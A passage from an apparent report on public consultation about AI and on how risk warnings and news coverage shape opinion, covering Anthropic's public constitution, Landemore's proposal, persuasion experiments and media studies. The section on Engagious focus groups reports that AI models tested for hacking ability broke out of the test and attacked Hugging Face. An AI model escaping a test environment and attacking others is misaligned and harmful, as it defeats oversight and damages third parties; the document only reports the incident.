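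The 2023 survey on AI risks came closest to asking about catastrophe. It was one of the "Alignment Assemblies" that the Collective Intelligence Project had created to explore how the public could shape AI, as described in its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. Speaking before the full report was ready, Tang took the main message to be that people wanted good governance and didn't want OpenAI adjusting its models for everyone in private. That concern is more about who makes the decisions than about any particular danger. Acting on it would be awkward for a company, which would have to give up some control.

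OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded methods for consulting the public rather than a consultation itself. Each of the ten teams received $100,000, so the programme cost about a quarter as much as South Korea's nuclear panel. Fish and Gölz's work on multiple statements was one of the ten projects. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. In January 2024 OpenAI announced a team to build on the results, and in August 2025 it published the survey listed in the table. Respondents mostly agreed with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. The survey had a real effect, since OpenAI changed some rules where people disagreed, but the company chose which disagreements to act on and declined to make other changes.

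Meta's Community Forums, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab helped to run, were more deliberative because participants discussed the issues in small groups before giving their final views. The subjects in 2023 and 2024 included whether chatbots should be open with users about how they work, how they should handle cultural differences, and how long they should keep people's data. Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, reports that they grew into a cross-industry effort, which produced the poll on AI agents. The forums show that a company can organise serious deliberation across many countries, although Meta asked about its own products.

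### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic's public constitution is the best-documented consultation run by an AI company. Anthropic already trained Claude with a written list of principles, using a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle. To find out what would happen if the public wrote the list, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's announcement of the results.

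The organisers recruited a sample that resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. In early trials without this filter, participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the project's research paper, argues that the filter should not have biased the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT requires much less interest in AI than reading about it and discussing it, so the sample probably left out many people who were uninterested in AI or avoided it.

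The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, but they also had to make more debatable choices, because a suggestion that is no use for training a model may still be useful to a government. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so. Less than three years later, submissions to Canada's People's Consultation asked almost the same question of OpenAI, after the company had not told police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

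Polis sorted the voters into two groups. The average statement scored 0.64, equivalent to about 80% agreement in both groups. To match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, the researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723, or about 85% agreement in both groups. They matched the length to make training easier, so the cut-off is not evidence of how much agreement a public rule should need.

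Roughly half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced information and on people with disabilities. Their constitution left out some of the clearest disagreements. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public's constitution gave no guidance on choosing between them. *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the project left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

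Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a test that measures whether models rely on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. Human raters found the two equally helpful. Anthropic also reported no significant difference in harmlessness, but the later paper reports a narrow advantage for the company's model, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why it was real, while the company's model refused to answer.

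When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The public therefore had a small effect on a product. *Collective Constitutional AI* warns that such work could distract from the need for public input on how companies are governed.

### Interviews with 81,000 users

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer. Within a week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The interviewer, a version of Claude, asked set questions and adapted its follow-ups to each person's answers. Claude then classified each interview by the person's main hope and all the worries they mentioned. Anthropic says its researchers check and interpret the tool's analysis.

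The most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. The most common worry was unreliable answers (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%) and human autonomy (21.9%). The autonomy category combined AI making decisions without oversight, people becoming passive, and companies forcing AI on people. It could therefore include both people who feared losing control of AI and people annoyed by an AI feature added to their word processor.

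The interviews are good evidence about Claude users who were willing to talk to Claude. As with the GM Nation? forms, their large number doesn't make them representative, because people who dislike AI are unlikely to have an account. Some 81% of participants said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it. The question about hopes also tilted the conversation, because it is hard to answer "stop" when asked "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"

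Follow-up questions may also have influenced people's answers. Many began by talking about productivity, then mentioned time with their families once the interviewer asked what they hoped productivity would bring. The questions may have uncovered a deeper wish, or suggested that people were expected to express one. Anthropic could test this by randomly assigning users different follow-ups. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* reports that outside researchers have also asked what research might lose when AI conducts the interviews.

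### Landemore's three stages

In August 2026, Landemore proposed using AI companies' reach to create a constitution for AI that most people in the world could accept. Bakker, who helped build the Habermas Machine, had raised the idea at a meeting in March.

The first stage of Landemore's proposal would be a consultation through chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's Gemini each have roughly a billion monthly users, so companies could put the same questions to hundreds of millions of people in one week. They would ask people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft within months and report the results by region, so that a global average did not hide differences.

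In the second stage, people would deliberate online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. Participants would test the draft and could replace parts of it. Taiwan has tried something similar on a national scale. In 2024 its government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about fraudulent online advertisements that used deepfakes. It then chose a representative group of 447 people and divided them into online groups of ten. Tang explains that AI only facilitated, and that people had to convince the nine others in their group before an idea could go forward. That summer Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify who paid for advertisements. The assembly had a specific problem and a government ready to act, which a worldwide discussion of AI would lack.

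The third stage would take several years. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly, which the United Nations would probably convene. That assembly could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

No court could enforce the finished constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners and other governments can cite against them. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on chips. The United States has little reason to fear exclusion from a chip deal, since its companies design most of the leading AI chips, but the threat would worry some other countries much more.

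### Is the fast stage worth having?

Landemore would start with chatbots because time may be short, and the earlier timing calculation supports her if the quick result is reasonably good. Collecting answers would be fast, but analysing them would take longer. Anthropic gathered its interviews in a week in December and published the results in March. Rival companies would also have to agree on the questions, which could take longer than collecting or analysing the answers.

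The most obvious objection is that chatbot users don't represent the public. Even a billion users are only about one in eight people, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI are not officially available in China. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote, and the plan is meant for a situation where time is short, so a slow correction would not be enough. A more practical remedy would be to ask the same questions at the same time to a random sample of people who don't use chatbots. If their answers were similar, the objection would be much weaker.

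A second problem is that AI models may understate the differences between people's moral views. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any society in the survey. Landemore suggests having several models debate the summary so that their disagreements are recorded. This would help only if the models had different biases. If they all leaned towards individualism, they could agree on a distorted summary, and the record of their debate would falsely reassure readers. Regional reports would be a better safeguard if people in each region could vote on whether the draft reflected their views.

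Companies would also control the questions. Landemore's are much broader than those the companies have asked so far, and the wording "never be allowed to do" permits answers that would cost them money. Her plan depends on executives agreeing to ask these questions, and she appeals to Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg by name. She wants the United Nations to ensure that companies do not end up owning a process they start. This would protect the last stage better than the first, but the first may be the only stage finished before a crisis.

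In September, Landemore and Tang put more weight on independence. They compared the AI race to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that the others will. They argued that companies and countries would likewise rather slow down together than race, but each needs assurance that its rivals are slowing down too. That requires a way to check and a witness whom all sides believe, and a company's own consultation could hardly be such a witness.

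The last objection is that nobody outside the companies could easily check the summary. Landemore hopes that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, would offer some scrutiny, but acknowledges that legitimacy depends on reasons that people can understand and judge. Polis results are clearly easier to check. Anthropic published the votes and code from its public constitution, so anyone can recalculate the scores and dispute the moderators' choices. Outsiders could not repeat an AI summary of a hundred million conversations in the same way. Reber points out that researchers know far more about judging translations than about judging whether a summary of a political debate is fair.

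Companies could still make a summary easier to check by giving the same anonymised sample of conversations to several independent teams and publishing all the summaries together. Some teams would use other companies' models, and at least one would use only human readers. If the human readers found widespread demand to stop building more powerful AI and the companies' models did not, the public would have reason to distrust the models' summaries.

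## How warnings about AI change what people think

Almost everyone who takes part in a consultation on advanced AI risks has already come across a warning about them, either in the news or in the organisers' briefing. Such a warning can change whether people believe in a risk, worry about it or support a policy to reduce it, and how well they understand the issue. These four outcomes are distinct, though researchers and campaigners often treat them as one. People can worry about a disaster they think unlikely, as the polls on extinction suggested, and they can support a ban on superintelligence without being able to explain how AI could escape human control.

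### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics argue that talk about extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

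Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, and how big their impact would be, although not every experiment included all three questions.

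The extinction headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and testing that many raises the risk of false positives. After they adjusted for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third experiment.

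The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its evidence supports. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Hoes and Gilardi describe their results as showing people's concerns, but the questions measured beliefs. A person who gives extinction 9 out of 10 for impact may only mean that extinction would be very bad. The experiments also can't show what happens inside institutions. A survey respondent can give two risks the same high rating, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the result leaves open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and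 regulators' attention.

### Longer articles

An American survey experiment in May 2024 used mock news articles of just over 400 words rather than headlines. One article described AI's potential benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and the other described its dangers in the same areas. The analysis covered 829 people who read the positive article, 877 who read the negative one and 1,330 who read only a short definition of AI.

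On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on daily life by 0.80 points and their support for developing it by 0.67. The positive article raised them by less, 0.40 and 0.24 points. The negative article also increased support for federal regulation, but by only 0.21 points. An earlier American experiment used a single sentence and an image. Among people who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55% supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read no argument.

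The study may overstate the articles' effects. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so its impatient participants stayed in. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem, and the gap in their expectations is still 1.2 points. However, the negative article was mainly about everyday dangers, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of extinction warnings.

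In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other severe harms from AI, and questioned them before and after. Participants became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. It was unclear whether their views on loss of human control changed, even though the excerpts warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

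Hou and colleagues report these results as Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A larger factor means stronger evidence that answers shifted, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift. The result on society is the firmest because participants answered the same question both times. The questions on safety testing and loss of control were different before and after, which could create an apparent change or hide a real one.

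The experiment mainly tested the effect of describing AI in human-like language. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some with phrases such as "how they think" and some without. The wording made little or no difference. People who write briefings can probably worry less about saying a model "thinks" and more about which dangers they include.

In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people in Germany an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. When the article did not describe the chatbot's manner, people who read a version stressing progress trusted AI 0.43 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those who read a version stressing risk. When the article also described the chatbot as warm or as precise, the paper's estimates imply a gap of almost zero. In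 a second experiment, 868 people read about AI and labour shortages and then used a chatbot. The article's slant had no direct effect on their trust in the chatbot.

Neither German experiment included a neutral article, so nobody can tell whether the good news raised trust or the bad news lowered it. Trust in a medical chatbot is also very different from belief in an AI catastrophe. The experiments are still useful to organisers because they suggest that the effect of a slanted article can fade once people have other information to judge by.

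The table puts the main effects on a common footing by dividing each one by the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

| What people read | What changed | Change in points | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines, first experiment | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | +0.28 | 7% |
| Negative mock article | Expected effects of AI on daily life | −0.80 | 13% |
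| Negative mock article | Support for federal regulation | +0.21 | 4% |
| Positive mock article | Expected effects of AI on daily life | +0.40 | 7% |
| German article stressing progress rather than risk | Trust in AI | +0.43 | 7% |

The comparison is rough because a point on one scale may not mean the same as a point on another. An average shift of 7% could come from everyone changing their views slightly or from a few people changing theirs a lot.

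### Fear and hope

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford, gives some idea of whose views change after reading warnings about AI. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read an article on how AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

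The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most, followed by the mixed one. The frightening article increased the share who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

The frightening article did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development, but all three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, though the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it. If a briefing describes a danger but leaves out possible remedies, a consultation may therefore underestimate how much regulation people would accept.

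Roniger used only one article for each emotion, so differences in the articles' facts or quality could explain some of the results. For example, readers found the frightening article less credible. The links between people's feelings and their policy views are only correlations. Roniger admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and said in a later comment that it was hard to make solid recommendations from this study alone.

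### What campaigners test

Campaigners are more narrowly interested in finding the message that gets people to act. For a decade, wealthy donors paid for efforts to persuade elite institutions that AI could end humanity. Safety advocates are now turning to social video to reach everyone else, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper describes one of these advocates, the Seismic Foundation, as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety.

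Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report the foundation's test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

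Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about extinction did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups.

This method only ranks messages against each other, so an extinction message could persuade many people and still rank below a message about jobs that persuaded more. There was no control group to show whether any message made people more likely to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist sharply lowered the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about average.

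*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a British trial from March 2026, in which the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction was again the weakest theme, scoring 14 out of 100. Since studies in two countries, using two methods, found similar results, it seems fairly safe to say that warning of extinction is a poor way to motivate people to act.

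The reason is less clear. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI. Roniger's results don't fit the first explanation very well, because the frightening article made readers slightly more likely to say they would look for information and talk to others about the risk.

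Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. They want to mobilise people over jobs and children in the hope that governments will respond with independent audits and testing before release, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that politicians might stop at something like age limits for chatbots. Their strategy may be a sensible way to win regulation, but it is a poor way to find out what the public thinks about catastrophe. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and children hasn't said what risk of disaster is acceptable, and a government would be wrong to count the signature as support for halting superintelligence.

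Other researchers are just as open about their purpose. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, calls a "massive mainstream global movement" essential and reports that short explanations increased concern about AI and support for regulating it in a pilot with 100 participants. On the other side, *Persuasion with precision*, by the consultancy Teneo, reports that only one of the pro-AI arguments it tested in Britain changed minds, raising support for AI from 45% to 56%. Teneo calls the first figure "referendum-losing" and the second "referendum-winning". If that is even roughly right, an organiser could decide a close vote by including or leaving out one argument.

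*Paper Summary*, an account of an earlier study of extinction warnings in the United States and the Netherlands, reports that people generally trusted mainstream media more than YouTube channels. By moving to social video, campaigners may reach more people but convince a smaller share of them.

### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, one of the book's authors and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed attendees before and after the event, and matched the answers of 89 attendees who completed both surveys.

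Participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but this overstates the change, because the bands are wide and 61% of participants did not change their answer.

| How much people said they had known about the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
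|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. Newcomers moved up most, as one would expect if experienced people had already heard the case and made up their minds. But the groups are tiny. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved up, so the true share could be anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths, and the fall among experts comes from two people.

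Another problem is that survey respondents reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just changed their mind might well conclude that they hadn't known much before, and this alone could produce part of the pattern.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before anyone spoke, its median estimate was already about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Soares, the main speaker, co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and had an obvious interest in finding that the talk worked. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The paper acknowledges most of these limits. A fairer test would randomly assign people from the same audience to one of two evenings with opposing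 speakers, and have somebody else run the survey.

### A real incident instead of executives' warnings

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI models it was testing for hacking ability had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The research firm Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time and changed its script to include the incident.

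Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people signal their reactions moment by moment as they listen to a script. The first script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

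The second script replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer came across as scaremongering. Many participants were horrified and mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction. Most had not heard of the incident before. An incident can be in the news for weeks without reaching much of the public, so whoever tells people about it has much influence over what they conclude.

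The evidence is thin, though. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or how large the effect was, and it also changed its script between the rounds. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may have made some sceptics more receptive, and it dropped an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. Some of the improvement could have come from these changes, or from different people attending. But the result is plausible, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and until July they had few real examples of AI getting out of control.

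Engagious does not say who commissioned the work. The firm's business is to "test, refine, and validate" its clients' messages, and in its report it recommends a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the client presumably wanted to promote regulation. The groups also heard an optimistic script, but Engagious itself describes it as full of weak arguments, so its failure is no surprise. Supporters of faster AI development would surely have picked better arguments.

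In the first round, participants supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A government that finds strong support for a kill switch therefore can't conclude that people expect AI to escape control.

The attack is good evidence that a model can break out of a test and harm a company, but much weaker evidence that AI could kill everyone. A script that moves directly from the first claim to the second may leave listeners more certain than the facts justify.

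### Which outcomes the studies measured

| Study | Belief | Worry | Policy support | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines | Yes | Feelings about AI, in one experiment | In one experiment | No |
| Mock articles, United States | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Excerpts on catastrophic risks | Yes | No | No | Only to screen out careless readers |
| Risk and progress articles, Germany | Trust in AI | Fear | No | No |
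| Fearful and hopeful articles | Yes | Fear while reading | Yes | No |
| Seismic Foundation's messages | No | No | Which message would prompt action | No |
| Harvard talk | Yes | No | Whether the risk should be a global priority | No |
| Engagious focus groups | Whether the risk seemed plausible | Reactions to the script | Yes | No |

None of the studies measured understanding as an outcome. Hou and colleagues came closest with a nine-question reading test, but they used it to exclude people who got fewer than seven answers right. At Harvard, average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and newcomers gained most. The paper presents this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally mean that people who had heard a persuasive speaker felt surer without knowing more.

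The purpose of a study affects what its researchers measure. Trippenbach and colleagues, Wilson and the unnamed client of Engagious wanted people to act or to support safety rules, so a knowledge quiz would not have helped them. Soares is a campaigner as well as a researcher. The academics behind the headline experiments, the mock articles and the German studies had no such goal, but they also had little reason to measure knowledge because they were testing theories about persuasion.

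Most of these studies also gave people only one side of the argument and questioned them straight afterwards. The 2023 YouGov experiment on a six-month pause gave some people both sides, and their support for the pause was much the same as everyone else's.

Researchers could easily test whether a warning about loss of control improves understanding. They could randomly assign people to read the warning, a sceptical reply, both or neither, then test everyone's knowledge and views immediately afterwards and again a month later. If the warning alone raised worry but not knowledge scores, organisers would have good reason not to use it as a briefing. If the people who read both texts scored best and their views changed least over the following month, organisers would know to send out both instead.

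## How news coverage affects the quality of debate

Everyone in an experiment reads the warning the researchers give them, but people ordinarily choose their own news, skip most stories and hear about others from friends. The effect of alarming coverage therefore depends partly on how much of it there is.

### How alarmist the coverage is

Some critics think a great deal of AI news coverage is alarming. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* claims that dystopian depictions dominate, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) quotes headlines such as "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". Anyone who looks for alarming headlines can find them, so content analysis is a better guide to how common such coverage is. Researchers fix the outlets and dates beforehand and code all the articles by the same rules.

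A review of 30 early studies of AI news coverage, described in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that coverage was largely positive and had an economic slant. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a more cautious tone in three elite American newspapers. Benefits were more prominent than costs in 46% of articles, and costs were more prominent in 37%. The most common complaint was that AI didn't work well enough, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The articles date from the year to June 2022, before ChatGPT, so they can't show whether the same newspapers are alarmist now.

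News articles linking AI with danger became much more common after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared AI articles on popular free news sites in the six months before and after the launch. The share containing language about danger rose only from 38% to 45%, but the sites published more than six times as many AI articles, so the number with such language rose from roughly 300 to nearly 2,300. Two coders also read samples of the sentences about danger and found that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch and about two-thirds afterwards. Much of that increase came from specific worries such as fraud, though the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats also doubled.

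Extinction is a small part of news coverage of AI. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found existential risks in 7% of articles that reported some harm from AI, or under 3% of all the AI articles they collected. These figures are rough, because the AI model's classifications of harms often differed from those of human coders. The proportion may have been higher in Spain, where *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* identified 878 statements about specific risks in six newspapers during ChatGPT's first year. "Risks to civilization and humanity" was one of the two most common categories, but that label could cover much more than extinction, and the year included the most publicised expert warnings.

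North American news is more negative about AI than news from China, India or the Middle East, but it is also more negative about other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) found that about 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of articles on other subjects. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but this gap shrank to five points once the researchers adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since an article about a dangerous AI system is negative because of the danger.

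American outlets differ over which AI dangers they cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that misuse of AI appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets, often as an alleged attempt to make AI "woke". When these outlets covered safety failures, they concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-wing outlets concentrated on unreliable systems. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) argues that Fox News has presented AI risk mainly as a threat from China, as overreach by the left and as a matter of individual responsibility. A regular viewer could be very alarmed about AI without thinking much about whether people can control it.

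| Study | Outlets | Period | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | New York Times, Washington Post, Wall Street Journal | July 2021–June 2022 | Three students coded 208 articles for benefits, costs and hype |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 free sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India | June 2022–May 2023 | Software labelled 49,120 sentences, and two people checked samples |
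| Allaham and colleagues, worldwide | 157 outlets in 27 countries | January 2022–October 2024 | An AI model sorted the harms in 16,312 articles |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets in four regions | January 2022–September 2024 | Two AI models stated the moral and tone of 12,924 articles |
| Hansen | Fox News | Since ChatGPT's release | Discourse analysis, which interprets patterns of language |

None of the counts extends to 2026, when alarming events gave journalists far more to report. The counts also record tone or subject rather than accuracy, so a correct report that an AI model had broken out of a test and attacked a company would count as negative in all of them. The evidence suggests that coverage expressed more worry after 2022, but it can't show how much of that worry was exaggerated.

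### How a warning grows and changes

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the idea of the social amplification of risk to explain why some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern. Information about a danger passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, campaigners and officials, who each pass on only some of it and add an interpretation. The public's reaction depends on the volume of information, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. People then act, such as by boycotting a product, and the effects can spread to other companies or technologies. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, killed nobody directly but did enormous damage to the nuclear industry.

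The stations in Kasperson's framework, such as news outlets, can also weaken the signal about a risk. People may hear too little about a danger that is familiar or undramatic, such as radon gas in homes. The framework therefore helps explain complacency as much as panic.

A British example from June 2023 shows how news coverage can change a warning about AI. Matt Clifford, an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI, told TalkTV that within two years models might help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks that could kill "many humans", though not all. He also said that nobody knew how fast AI would develop and that two years was at the fast end of the predictions. Headlines the next day warned that AI could kill many people within two years. Most readers would have taken this as a forecast that AI itself would attack humanity. Clifford protested on Twitter that the headlines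 did not reflect his views.

On 7 June, two days after the interview, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global AI safety summit. An international summit takes longer than two days to arrange, so the government was probably not simply reacting to alarming headlines. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and all three had then signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The headlines may have made the summit easier to justify to voters, but direct access to the prime minister probably had more influence on the decision.

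Calling a public reaction amplified implies that somebody knows the true size of the risk. This is an especially serious weakness of the amplification framework when it is applied to AI, because nobody knows how large the risk from loss of control is. Researchers can still check whether a headline matches its source, as in Clifford's case, but they can't say by how much, if at all, public concern exceeds the risk.

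### British newspapers and GM food

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on the television programme *World in Action* that rats fed GM potatoes had suffered stunted growth and weakened immune systems. He had not published the research. The institute suspended him within days, which gave journalists a second story, about a silenced scientist.

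Coverage increased sharply the following February, when some 20 scientists publicly supported Pusztai. The Mirror's front page depicted Tony Blair as Frankenstein's monster after he said he was happy to eat GM food. The Daily Mail, the Express and the Independent on Sunday ran campaigns. John Durant and Nicola Lindsey, who studied the coverage for Parliament's science office, found that political reporters and commentators took over much of the story from science correspondents as it grew.

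Pusztai's experimental potatoes were never on sale. The GM soya and tomato paste sold in British shops contained different genes, but newspapers treated the potatoes as evidence about "Frankenstein food" in general. By the time the Royal Society judged in June 1999 that the study was too flawed to support any conclusion, several large supermarkets had promised to remove GM ingredients from their own products.

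The GM food scare did not obviously teach people much. In the European Commission's Eurobarometer surveys, only about 35% of Europeans knew in 1996 that ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and the figure was the same in 1999. These figures cover all of Europe, so British knowledge could have risen a little. Support for GM food in Britain fell between those surveys and had partly recovered by 2002, which suggests that many people had not formed a lasting opinion.

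The newspapers raised a wider range of arguments than official committees, which had concentrated on whether each product was safe to eat. The papers asked whether shoppers should be able to avoid GM food, who would profit from it and what it would do to wildlife. The potato story misled readers who saw nothing else, but the newspapers' campaigns also raised questions that had to be taken seriously in the later GM Nation? debate.

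Shoppers alarmed about GM food could refuse to buy it, and supermarkets responded within weeks. People can't avoid a loss of control over AI by switching to a different chatbot, so alarm about AI is more likely to lead to demands on governments, or to resignation if people think governments won't listen.

### When balanced information divides people

News coverage might divide people even if it isn't alarming. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and colleagues tested this in a study of nanotechnology, published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. They questioned about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. Some read only a short definition, while others also read two balanced paragraphs on possible benefits and risks.

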